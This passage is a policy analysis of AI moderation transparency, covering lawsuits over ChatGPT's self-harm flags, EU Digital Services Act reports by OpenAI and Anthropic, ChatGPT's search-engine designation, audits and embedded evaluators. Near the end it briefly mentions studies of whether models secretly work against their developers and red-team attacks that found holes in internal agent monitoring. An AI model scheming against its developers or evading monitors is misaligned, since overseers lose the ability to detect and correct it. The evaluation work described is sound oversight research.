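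If these numbers are right, 196 of the flagged messages scored 50% or less, so the system flagged messages at a fairly low threshold, and the failure would lie mainly in what OpenAI did with the flags. But the classifier itself would also have failed if, as the parents allege, it gave a score of 0% to the last photograph he uploaded, which showed preparations for suicide.

The source of the scores is unclear. The complaint presents them as OpenAI's own records, but attributes the photograph's score to OpenAI's public Moderation API. The parents found the conversations on their son's devices, so their lawyers could have run the messages and images through the API afterwards. In that case, the scores may differ from those of the filter inside ChatGPT.

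The complaint also quotes OpenAI's claim that the API detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. Even a useless filter can have high accuracy when the content is rare. If one message in 1,000 concerned self-harm, a filter that flagged nothing would be 99.9% accurate.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It told the court that the chatbot had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Both sides' counts could be correct, because one covers what the classifier flagged and the other covers what the model wrote.

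In the other case, *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a woman alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to stalk and harass her. She says that OpenAI deactivated his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity on August 28, 2025 and rejected his appeal the same day, then restored the account the next day and told him the ban had been incorrect. She knows this from emails he copied to her, but she doesn't have his chat logs.

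Her allegations show why even reversals are hard to interpret. The appeal failed, so a table like Anthropic's might record one ban, one appeal and no successful appeals, even though the user got his account back. The Santa Clara Principles ask companies to count accounts restored without an appeal, but this user had appealed, so his case doesn't clearly belong in that count either. A reversal also normally suggests that the ban was a mistake, but the plaintiff argues that the ban was right and should not have been lifted. The user was arrested in January 2026 and charged with offences including communicating bomb threats. After she sued in April, a judge said that his account would stay blocked, Bloomberg Law reported.

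The ban notice, as the complaint quotes it, named the broad category but did not identify a conversation or specify whether a classifier or a person had found the problem. This is less information than the Santa Clara Principles recommend giving users. The plaintiff's lawyers also say that OpenAI had never publicly disclosed a "Mass Casualty Weapons" classifier. The notice doesn't prove that a classifier of that name exists, since the phrase could be a policy heading that covers several filters. OpenAI's system cards describe filters for biological and chemical threats, but they don't give the number of accounts OpenAI has banned because of those filters, or the number of those bans it later reversed.

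## The EU reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have filed

OpenAI and Anthropic choose what to put on their transparency pages, but the EU Digital Services Act (DSA) sets out what they must report about moderation in Europe. Article 15 requires online services that carry or store other people's information to publish a report at least once a year, with exceptions for small companies. The report must cover orders from national authorities, complaints, and the restrictions the company imposed. For automated moderation, it must also include indicators of accuracy and the possible rate of error. Article 15 comes closer than the EU's code for AI models or California's SB 53 to making companies publish a filter's error rate.

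### Who has to report what

Some kinds of service have more duties than others. The table follows the summary in the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, with examples added.

| Kind of service | Example | Main reporting duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any intermediary service | A search engine | A yearly report under Article 15 |
| Hosting service, which stores information at users' request | Cloud storage | Also counts of notices about illegal content, and a statement of reasons to each user whose content it restricts (Article 17) |
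| Online platform, which also makes that information public | A message board | Also counts of out-of-court disputes and of suspensions for misuse, and copies of its statements for a public database (Article 24) |
| Very large platform or search engine | YouTube, Google Search | Also a report every six months, with details of the moderation staff and accuracy in each EU language |

In a *statement of reasons*, a company tells a user what it restricted, which law or rule it relied on, whether it used automation and how to appeal. For example, if OpenAI removed a customised chatbot from its GPT Store for hateful content, it should send a statement to the person who built the chatbot. The Commission has run the public database of these statements since September 2023, which leaves out personal data and the restricted content.

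The DSA calls search engines intermediary services but doesn't say whether they are hosting services. If they aren't, they have to publish the yearly report but don't have to give anyone a statement of reasons. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that search engines do host information, because they store users' queries to personalise results, but acknowledges that scholars have not reached a consensus.

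ChatGPT's search function is a search engine, and Lorente and Gardhouse argue that public GPTs make ChatGPT an online platform too, since any registered user can find and open them. They don't think conversations shared by link do the same, because only people with the link can read them.

Since July 2025, companies have had to use a common template for their reports. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires a spreadsheet format that software can read and sets the same reporting periods for all companies. The first reports in this format were due in February 2026.

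### What OpenAI and Anthropic filed

OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, ChatGPT Search, GPTs, its developer forum and the first version of its video generator, Sora. OpenAI cites both Article 15 and the part of Article 24 that applies only to online platforms, so it evidently accepts that at least one of these services is a platform. OpenAI received no orders from EU governments to remove content or provide information under the DSA during the year.

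The other counts are in spreadsheets published with the letter, and OpenAI's notes on its methods show that they are easy to misinterpret. OpenAI records warnings to users as suspensions of service. If it warned 1,000 people and suspended 50, the spreadsheet would show 1,050 suspensions. Anthropic's worldwide ban count excludes warnings. OpenAI also counts each action separately, so removing one item and closing its owner's account adds two to the total.

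The response times also need careful reading. For each broad category of notice, OpenAI takes the median of the subcategories' medians, regardless of how many notices each subcategory contains. If one subcategory had 1,000 notices with a median of 2 hours and another had three notices with a median of 200 hours, the category's published median would be 101 hours, even though OpenAI had dealt with about half of the notices within 2 hours.

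Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) is a two-page overview that accompanies a separate template with the counts. It covers May to December 2025 and only the parts of Claude.ai that Anthropic considers subject to the DSA, but it does not list those parts. Anthropic says that it acts against accounts that break its rules, and that it and its outside search provider block web addresses with illegal or prohibited content. It adds that the template's format "is not always suitable for a service like Claude.ai".

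Readers cannot calculate the European share of Anthropic's bans by comparing this filing with its worldwide figures, because the worldwide count for late 2025 starts in July instead of May and covers all of the company's products. Anthropic also says its EU user numbers are "well below" the 45 million at which the strictest duties can apply, but does not give the number.

### How little an accuracy indicator can reveal

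In its filing for 2024, OpenAI described two automated systems. One counts each account's violations, sends warnings and can close the account after repeated misuse, although people usually judge the individual violations. The other removes GPTs from the store or stops their builders from sharing them.

OpenAI gave no accuracy figure for the account system. For GPTs, it cited only its new moderation model's 42% improvement on an internal test. OpenAI didn't publish the scores behind that percentage, and readers couldn't have calculated an error rate from them anyway. The scores measure the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all possible thresholds, while an error rate depends on the particular threshold OpenAI chooses for removing GPTs.

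The test also matches the reporting period poorly. OpenAI announced the new model in September 2024, about seven months into the ten-and-a-half-month period, so the older model probably made many of the decisions. OpenAI named ten languages in which the new model beat the old one's score in English, but only seven of them are among the EU's 24 official languages.

OpenAI probably has better evidence. According to the same filing, human raters periodically check the classifiers' decisions, so OpenAI could publish how often the raters disagree with the classifiers. The 2025 cover letter has two sentences on automated moderation and no figures, and it refers readers to the spreadsheets for the company's data.

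A company can also give exact figures that reveal very little. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first reports in the new format from eight large social media platforms. The platforms reported accuracy (the share of all decisions that were right), precision and recall. With *h* for the share of tested items that really broke the rules, the three figures should fit together like this:

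1 − accuracy = *h* × [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

The first term in the square brackets covers violations that the filter missed, and the second covers harmless items that it flagged. The last column below solves for *h*, the mixture of content that each platform must have tested if it used the standard definitions and measured everything on one sample.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
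|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Below about 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Below about 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | No possible value |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.8% | 98.65% | About 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | About 1% |

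YouTube's automated system caught only 15 of every 10,000 violations (a recall of 0.15%). Its accuracy was high because only about 1.08% of items broke the rules, so a filter that never flagged anything would also have been 98.92% accurate. Facebook's filter missed nearly half of the violations, but its accuracy still rounds to 100%.

The last column suggests that the platforms tested their filters on very different samples. TikTok's figures fit a sample in which almost everything broke the rules, perhaps because it checked only posts that had already been flagged. YouTube's fit a sample closer to ordinary uploads, so comparing TikTok's 91.8% with YouTube's 98.92% doesn't show which filter was better. Snapchat's three figures can't all come from one sample, because its precision and recall would put accuracy at about 89% or higher. Snapchat reported by country instead of by language, so it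 may have averaged its results in a way that made the figures inconsistent.

An AI company could fill in the same fields just as unhelpfully. To make its figures useful, it would need to describe the sample and say who labelled it.

### Is a refusal content moderation?

An accuracy figure covers only what the company counts as content moderation. Article 3 of the DSA defines this as work aimed at detecting and dealing with content that is illegal or breaks the company's terms, and that is "provided by recipients of the service". On a social network, that means users' posts. A chatbot's answers come from the model, so its refusal to write something may not count as moderation.

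Neither company appears to count refusals. OpenAI's 2024 filing covers ChatGPT only where OpenAI closed an account or moderated a specific feature, such as shared links. Anthropic describes its model's training as "safety-by-design", in addition to the content moderation in its report. It lists "prompt classifiers" as part of safety-by-design, but the next section describes classifiers that detect violations in real time as part of enforcement. The overview doesn't make clear which category includes a prompt blocked by a classifier.

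The narrow reading starts from who wrote the text. Lorente and Gardhouse cite the legal scholar Philipp Hacker and colleagues, who argue that people who prompt a model request information but hardly provide it. Hacker and colleagues also point to a 2011 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice that a website can lose its legal protection as a host if it stops being neutral, for instance by promoting its users' offers. A company whose model writes the text is even less neutral. But the judgment concerned liability for illegal content, so it doesn't settle what a company has to report.

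After a refusal, the user's prompt also usually stays in the chat history, where the user can read, edit and resend it, but when Facebook deletes a post, other people can no longer see it. Article 17 is about restrictions on information that users provide, and it is hard to say what user-provided information a model restricts when it declines to write a poem.

The case for the wide reading starts with prompts. Lorente and Gardhouse accept that a model's outputs don't meet the definition of hosted information, but they argue that prompts do, since users write them and expect the service to store them. They are arguing that ChatGPT is a hosting service, not that refusals count as moderation. Their argument still helps the wide reading, because an input classifier looks for prompts that break the company's terms and stops them from having any effect, which fits the words "detecting" and "dealing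 with" quite naturally.

The companies' practice supports this reading too. OpenAI reports accounts that it closes because of what their owners typed. If a prompt counts as user-provided content when it leads to a ban, it presumably also does when a filter blocks it. Defenders of the narrow reading can reply that the DSA's definition mentions suspending and closing accounts, but not declining to answer.

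Both companies also report blocking web pages in search results, although their users didn't write those pages. A possible explanation is that website owners are also users, because they provide their pages to reach readers through the search engine. That explanation doesn't apply to text that the company's own model writes.

The case for counting an intervention therefore varies by layer:

| What the company does | What it acts on | Does it count as content moderation? |
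|---|---|---|
| Closes an account because of its prompts | User's prompts and account | Yes |
| Removes a custom GPT from the store | User's instructions and files | Yes |
| Blocks a prompt with an input classifier | User's prompt | Unclear, but there is a good case for it |
| Declines through the model's training | User's prompt, before any answer exists | Unclear |
| Blocks an answer with an output classifier | Model's text | Probably not, unless the answer repeats the user's material |

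A practical objection to the wide reading is that it might require too many statements. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports that ChatGPT's search features have an average of 185.6 million monthly users in the EU. If each user received one refusal a month, and each refusal needed a statement, OpenAI would have to issue about 1.1 billion statements in half a year. The database could probably handle that many, since it received about 3.7 billion in the second half of 2025, but a billion nearly identical entries would be of little use. Article 15 requires only totals, so OpenAI could report how many prompts its classifiers blocked, by subject, without sending a statement for each one.

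The same uncertainty affects people who want to complain about an answer the model did give. In September 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, used an account for a fictional 13-year-old in Ireland to report 20 ChatGPT answers about self-harm and eating disorders through OpenAI's EU form. OpenAI sent one reply in two weeks, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, and it didn't identify the answer it concerned. The DSA entitles people who report illegal posts on a social network to a decision. It is less clear that someone reporting these ChatGPT answers would have the same right, because a model wrote them and harmful advice isn't always illegal.

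The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, but it has not designated the chat function in its own right. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that it remains to be seen whether the Commission ever will.

### Platforms' filings as a warning

Social media companies' data is still unreliable, even though they have reported under the DSA for longer and the law was written for their services. The Commission aligned the categories in the new template with those in the database so researchers could compare the two. Trujillo and colleagues made this comparison for the second half of 2025, using 630 million statements of reasons.

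For actions platforms took on their own initiative under their terms, Facebook's reported total and the number of matching statements it sent to the database were within about 7% of each other. Other platforms had much larger gaps. YouTube reported 30 million such actions on user content and sent 170,000 statements. LinkedIn reported 4 million and sent 150,000, while X reported nearly 21 million and sent none.

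The information about automation was no more consistent. X labelled nearly all its statements as decisions made without automation, and it often made those decisions on the day the content appeared. Yet X's report attributed 93% of its own-initiative actions to automation alone, according to Maynard's *Two Readings of “Own Initiative” on DSA Table 6*. Pinterest's report put that share at 99%, but fewer than 1% of its statements recorded automated detection. For Snapchat's report, Trujillo and colleagues give 19.8 million own-initiative actions, while Maynard gives 11.3 million.

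Unclear instructions cause some of these problems. One column heading in the template refers to *detection* "with solely automated means", but the instruction below it refers to *measures* taken solely by automated means. The difference would matter for OpenAI, which uses classifiers to scan uploaded images for child sexual abuse material, temporarily removes anything suspicious and has a person decide whether to remove it permanently. That case fits the heading, because software alone found the image, but arguably not the instruction, because a person made the final decision.

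The term "own initiative" is just as ambiguous. The template excludes actions that follow a government order or a formal notice of illegal content. If a user reports a chatbot for breaking OpenAI's rules, without claiming that it is illegal, the resulting removal can still count as OpenAI's own initiative. Maynard found that most platforms put almost all their statements in the database under that category, while Snapchat attributed 72% of its statements to formal notices. An AI company could appear to rely more or less on users' reports just by redesigning its reporting form.

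The database also lacks data on the language of the moderated content, which *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) criticised after examining 439 million statements from the database's first four months. This omission matters a great deal for AI filters because tests of Copilot's election filter found large differences between languages, which a database like this couldn't reveal. The new reports are supposed to help by giving accuracy for each language, but only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24, while X covered seven.

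The data still has some uses. Papaevangelou and Votta used it to establish that platforms applied 99% of their decisions across the whole EU and European Economic Area, and that automated decisions tended to be faster. Researchers could also use the database to catch contradictions in the companies' reports, as they did with X. For chatbots, that check works only for the few features that require public statements, such as a store for custom GPTs. If OpenAI started adding blocked prompts to its yearly totals, outsiders would have no other records to check them against.

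Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights* reports that the Commission counted 165 million appeals to online platforms over two years, about 30% of which succeeded. Anthropic's 10.6% success rate for early 2026 isn't comparable, because appeals on most platforms can concern a single post or product listing, while Anthropic's concern whole accounts. A user who gets a mistaken refusal from Claude has no ban to appeal, so that mistake wouldn't appear in Anthropic's figure.

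## ChatGPT's EU designation, independent audits and researcher data access

OpenAI describes its own moderation in its Article 15 filings, and outsiders have very little to check them against. That may change because the European Commission designated ChatGPT a *very large online search engine* (VLOSE) on August 31, 2026. This is the DSA's strictest tier for search services, and it covers those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT creates, undergo yearly independent audits and give researchers access to data.

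Until then, Google Search and Microsoft's Bing were the only two VLOSEs. According to PPC Land (2026), a news site about online advertising, OpenAI had declared an average of 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search features, compared with 364 million for Google Search and 119 million for Bing. Companies supply these numbers themselves, and the Commission publishes them without endorsing their counting methods. The method makes little difference here, because OpenAI's newer figure of 185.6 million is more than four times the threshold for designation.

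The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", one that converses with users and can also search the web. According to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, the DSA's definition of a search engine allows results in any format, so a written summary can count as well as a list of links. OpenAI did not contest the label, according to Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*.

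### Does the designation cover ordinary chat?

*Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the designation may leave most conversations that don't involve the web uncovered. Someone who sends ChatGPT 100 messages a month counts as a search user even if only five of them trigger a search. The DSA should apply when a user asks who is standing in a local election, but it may not when the user then talks through whom to vote for.

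Many of the most worrying conversations could fall outside the designation. For example, a model doesn't need to search for anything to write the kind of self-harm advice that the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported.

The legal news service MLex reported that a cross-party group of EU lawmakers has asked the Commission whether search and chat are one service or two, and whether treating them as two would leave gaps. The answer isn't in the press release. The Commission had not yet published the decision itself when Tobias Mast, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, commented on it in the institute's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026).

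The main argument for including chat comes from Article 34, which requires OpenAI to assess risks from its service and its "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that the chat function is such a system. ChatGPT automatically runs a search when it determines that a question needs one, so a single conversation can switch between the two functions without the user choosing either. The Commission also tells OpenAI to assess harm to minors and to users' mental well-being, which can arise at least as easily in a conversation as in a search.

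In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the recommender systems of X, a designated service, and Grok, the chatbot built into it. The case is an imperfect precedent for ChatGPT because Grok can post publicly on X, while most ChatGPT conversations are private.

Two other designations support the narrow reading. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social networking features, not its messaging, and WhatsApp for Channels, a broadcasting feature with 51.7 million monthly EU users. A private conversation with a chatbot looks more like a message than a public post. If being in the same app were enough to make something a related system, limiting those designations to particular features would have had little effect.

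More generally, Mast notes that the EU wrote the DSA for services that distribute other people's content. Search engines were already a special case, and chatbots fit even less well because they also create content. For example, very large services must give users the option of recommendations that aren't based on profiling. Olaizola Rosenblat points out that even with memory switched off, ChatGPT bases its answers on what the user revealed earlier in the same conversation, so it is unclear what would satisfy that rule.

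The messaging precedents are weaker than they look, though, because WhatsApp can deliver a private message without Channels, while the same model writes ChatGPT's answers whether or not it has searched. The case for covering the parts that search and chat share, such as the model's training and the filters, is therefore stronger than the case for covering every conversation. Vermeulen and Lemoine similarly argue that even if chat isn't a related system, Article 34 allows scrutiny of how the model is designed and used, because this affects the information that reaches users.

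The narrow reading would also be hard to apply to filters. OpenAI's topic classifiers check every conversation, with or without a search. If a filter blocks a prompt before the model has decided whether to search, nobody can say whether that prompt belonged to the search service. OpenAI would have to report on the filter as a whole or leave out the prompts blocked before that decision.

Some of these problems might have been smaller if the Commission had also designated ChatGPT as a platform. Lorente and Gardhouse had argued for a hybrid of the two categories. Stan objects that the platform label would have implied that a model's answers are third-party material, which could have given OpenAI the legal protection that platforms get for their users' posts. But Lorente and Gardhouse base their argument for the label on public GPTs, which users build. If enough people used those GPTs, the Commission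 could have applied the label to them alone, without treating the model's own answers as third-party material.

### What each duty could reveal

Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require OpenAI to assess and reduce systemic risks. Both kinds of filter error are relevant, because a false negative can expose a child to harmful advice or help spread illegal content, and a false positive can interfere with access to information. Access to information is a fundamental right in the EU, and the Commission lists harm to fundamental rights among the risks to assess. This makes the DSA broader than California's SB 53 and the safety chapter of the EU's code for AI models, which focus on extreme harms. In the Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026), Lena-Maria Boswald of the think tank Interface said that OpenAI already had to manage risks under the AI Act but that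 the DSA "could widen the scope".

OpenAI must also assess risks before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. If a major change to ChatGPT's filters counted as such a feature, OpenAI would have to consider both kinds of error in advance. A weak assessment could still describe the filters in general terms, as many system cards do, without giving an error rate. However, the designation gives the Commission the power to investigate how the service works, including any related system, which readers of a system card don't have.

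Under Article 37, an independent auditor examines the company's compliance every year. *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, says the auditors verify whether the risk assessments and the measures taken in response are adequate. OpenAI will choose its own auditor, as it does with the evaluators it admits by contract, but the audit is mandatory.

An auditor with good access could answer questions that outside testers can't. Its own staff could label a random sample of blocked prompts to estimate what share were blocked by mistake. It could also run the same prompts with one filter switched off, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra by agreement with OpenAI.

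The audit's value depends heavily on what the auditor counts as adequate. Nobody has set an acceptable false-positive rate for a chatbot's filters, so an auditor could approve them after reading OpenAI's procedures and confirming that staff followed them. Even if the report were accurate, the public might learn nothing from it about how often the filters are wrong. It would be much more useful if the auditor published error rates for each layer and described the sample used to measure them.

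If the first audit covers a full year of the new duties, the auditor can't finish it before January 2028, so the public probably won't see the report until some time that year. A report on a shorter first period could appear sooner.

Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can request data for work that helps detect and understand systemic risks, or assess whether the company's response to them is adequate. Internal records of what the filters blocked seem to fit that purpose well. Under Article 40(12), researchers who haven't been vetted, including those at nonprofits, have a right to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface.

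The second right is less useful for a chatbot than for a social network, where researchers can collect millions of public posts. Public GPTs are the clearest equivalent of such posts. A researcher could record which ones disappear from the store but wouldn't learn which filter had flagged them. It is less clear whether an answer that ChatGPT writes for any visitor who asks is "publicly accessible". If it is, researchers would have a much better argument for automating tests of the website, which the Max Planck group had to run by hand. Otherwise, researchers will learn very little about refusals through Article 40(12).

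### A request for blocked prompts

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether ChatGPT blocks harmless health questions more often in some languages than in others. She asks OpenAI for four counts for each month of 2027 in each of the EU's 24 official languages: total prompts, prompts blocked by the input classifier, prompts refused by the model, and prompts blocked by the output classifier. Her request covers 288 totals and 864 counts of blocks and refusals.

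Researchers apply for this kind of access through national regulators called Digital Services Coordinators. OpenAI's main EU establishment is in Dublin, so Ireland's coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, works with the Commission on supervising ChatGPT and would probably have the most say. The researcher would have to connect her request to a systemic risk. She could argue that wrongful blocks restrict access to health information, and that differences between languages show whether OpenAI's safeguards work equally well across the EU.

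Even without labels, monthly counts of blocked prompts would have shown roughly when Copilot's election filter became looser in 2024 and which languages the change affected. Researchers noticed the change only by chance.

They wouldn't show which blocks were mistakes. The table uses invented numbers for the input classifier in two languages.

| | German | Maltese |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in a month | 10,000,000 | 20,000 |
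| Blocked | 5,000 | 40 |
| Block rate | 0.05% | 0.20% |
| Wrongful blocks per 100,000 prompts, if 10% of blocks are mistakes in both languages | 5 | 20 |
| The same, if 10% are mistakes in German and 75% in Maltese | 5 | 150 |

Chance could easily move the Maltese count by a dozen in either direction, but that isn't enough to explain a block rate four times the German one. The filter might work poorly in Maltese, or Maltese speakers might have sent more harmful requests that month and every block was correct. To find out, a researcher would have to read the blocked prompts. She could read all 40 in Maltese, and a random sample of 400 would be enough for German. Sampling 400 from every language and layer would require up to 28,800 examples.

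Privacy would be OpenAI's strongest objection to sharing those examples, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses, relationships and crimes. Removing names wouldn't always protect them, because a detailed account of a rare disease can identify someone by itself. As a compromise, OpenAI could let the researcher read and label the prompts on a secure system and take away only the totals. The monthly counts are much less sensitive, though a count of one or two in a small language might still reveal something about a person. OpenAI could combine small groups or report them as "fewer than ten".

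The security objection also has some merit, because attackers might guess that the filters were weak in a language with an unusually low block rate. That is a reason to let the researcher see the full table in confidence and publish less detail but, as with Anthropic's filters, a weak reason to withhold the share of blocks that were mistakes.

OpenAI could also claim that the data contains trade secrets. It has already described its layers publicly in system cards, so a breakdown by layer would reveal little about the design. The number of prompts in each language is more commercially sensitive. Rounded totals would protect some of that information and still let the researcher judge whether a difference could be due to chance.

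Model refusals would be hard to count, because a refusal is ordinary text and OpenAI may have no log entry for it. OpenAI might have to use an automated judge to search a sample of conversations, and the results would then depend heavily on the judge's definition of refusal, as they did in the Max Planck group's larger study.

The researcher could avoid most of these objections by supplying her own labelled health questions, translated into all 24 languages, and asking OpenAI to run them through each layer separately and return the results. This would involve no users' conversations, and it would also show how the later layers handle prompts that an early filter normally stops. But OpenAI could reply that Article 40 gives access to data and doesn't oblige a company to run experiments. Test questions also can't show how often the filters make mistakes in real traffic.

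The dispute over scope could affect the request more than any of this. If OpenAI supplied counts only for conversations that involved a search, the researcher might get no data on the layer that blocks prompts before a search can begin.

### What to expect from the record so far

The early record of data access is discouraging. PPC Land reports that Germany's regulator had received eight applications from researchers under Article 40 by the end of 2025, and that the applicants had withdrawn six of them. At most two could therefore have succeeded by then. This suggests that few researchers had used the route, but eight applications are too few to predict how an Irish one would fare. It is also unclear from these figures whether the applicants who withdrew met obstacles or changed their plans.

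The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access under Article 40(4) of the DSA to study whether Google's AI Overviews, the written summaries above its search results, take readers away from news sites. The study isn't about moderation, but it shows that researchers can use the law to examine AI-written answers.

Yearly audits haven't made the largest platforms' reports reliable. The platforms that Trujillo and colleagues examined already have the same audit duty that OpenAI will have, yet X's report didn't match its entries in the public database, and Snapchat's accuracy figures were inconsistent with one another. An auditor could have found either problem with simple arithmetic. Auditors may still criticise those reports later, but the prospect of an audit didn't prevent the errors.

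The Commission has been more forceful. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its advertising repository and other breaches, and in May 2026 it fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million for failing to adequately assess the risks from illegal products. The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

Enforcement is slow, however, and the DSA sets no deadline for finishing a case. The last column of the table shows when each step would come for ChatGPT if the Commission opened a case and moved at the same speed as it did with Temu.

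| Step | Temu | ChatGPT at the same pace |
|---|---|---|
| Designation | May 31, 2024 | August 31, 2026 |
| Commission opens proceedings | October 31, 2024 | End of January 2027 |
| Preliminary findings | July 28, 2025 | Late October 2027 |
| Decision and fine | May 28, 2026 | Late August 2028 |

The filters will change many times before then. Anthropic, for example, rewrote the biology rules for Claude Fable 5 about two months after launch. By the time a report on ChatGPT's filters in 2027 comes out, OpenAI will probably have replaced the model and retrained the activation classifiers that depend on it. The report could still be a useful check on what OpenAI said at the time, but only if OpenAI keeps dated records of which version of each filter made each decision.

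## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The public probably won't see an EU audit of ChatGPT before 2028. Meanwhile, Anthropic and OpenAI have started letting outside evaluators work in their offices, as both promised in September 2026. Both have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

### METR at Anthropic

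Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun receiving "employee-like access". The team's six members have company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, adds that they can use internal tools and systems on almost the same terms as Anthropic's risk-assessment team.

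METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic uses evaluators because it can't publish safety information that would help malicious actors or competitors. An evaluator can read the confidential evidence and tell the public what it concludes.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first long report from inside the company, examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative,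 saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Readers of that report know what METR thinks and roughly what is missing, but they can't check much of the reasoning. Under the same terms, an assessment of a filter could call the error rate acceptable without giving the rate.

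### Four narrower pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with four organisations. According to passages quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the assessors get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers have, such as source code, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. Each assessor's access depends on its task.

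| Evaluator | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, a safety lab | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Versions of the model saved during the run, transcripts and monitoring records |
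| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected tests |
| Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings | Problems that appear during training | Researchers inside OpenAI, who report mainly to its staff |

The assessors write their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's principles for assessors, published in September, include time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense when a report describes a newly discovered way around a filter.

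Apollo says OpenAI may request redactions of evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights to explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency".

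Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out similar terms. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. But it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

A rule like that could have kept SecureBio's finding about GPT-6.2 Astra out of public view, because the weakness was in an early version that customers never used.

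### Are the moderation filters included?

OpenAI's initial assessments mostly do not examine whether the company wrongly blocks customers. It describes them as focused on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". The four projects cover how models behave while OpenAI trains and uses them, and whether its monitors catch misbehaviour.

METR's access at Anthropic is broad enough that it might include the customer filters, but its published reviews have focused on automated research and misaligned models. The closest match is Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, which will include "testing model safeguards", according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That could easily cover classifiers, although the tests may look only for harmful requests that get through.

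It is unclear whether any of these evaluators are allowed to see the classifiers' thresholds or the logs of blocked customer requests. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what information embedded evaluators should have or how they should report their findings.

Outsiders have tested detection systems from inside AI companies before. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents, and that a METR employee and one from Redwood Research later spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies. These systems monitor the companies' own agents, but a similar test of customer filters should be feasible.

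### What each kind of access adds

The standard argument for going inside comes from Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Three of the authors worked at Apollo Research, so the paper had some connection to organisations that would benefit from deeper access. Besides black-box access, it distinguishes three other kinds:

- *Grey-box access* adds some internal information, such as activations or probabilities.
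- *White-box access* opens the whole model, including its weights, and lets the auditor retrain it.
- *Outside-the-box access* covers the surrounding material, such as source code, training data, deployment details and the company's own test results.

A company can also let auditors run any analysis they like without letting them copy the weights, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access. For example, auditors could work on company computers in a company office.

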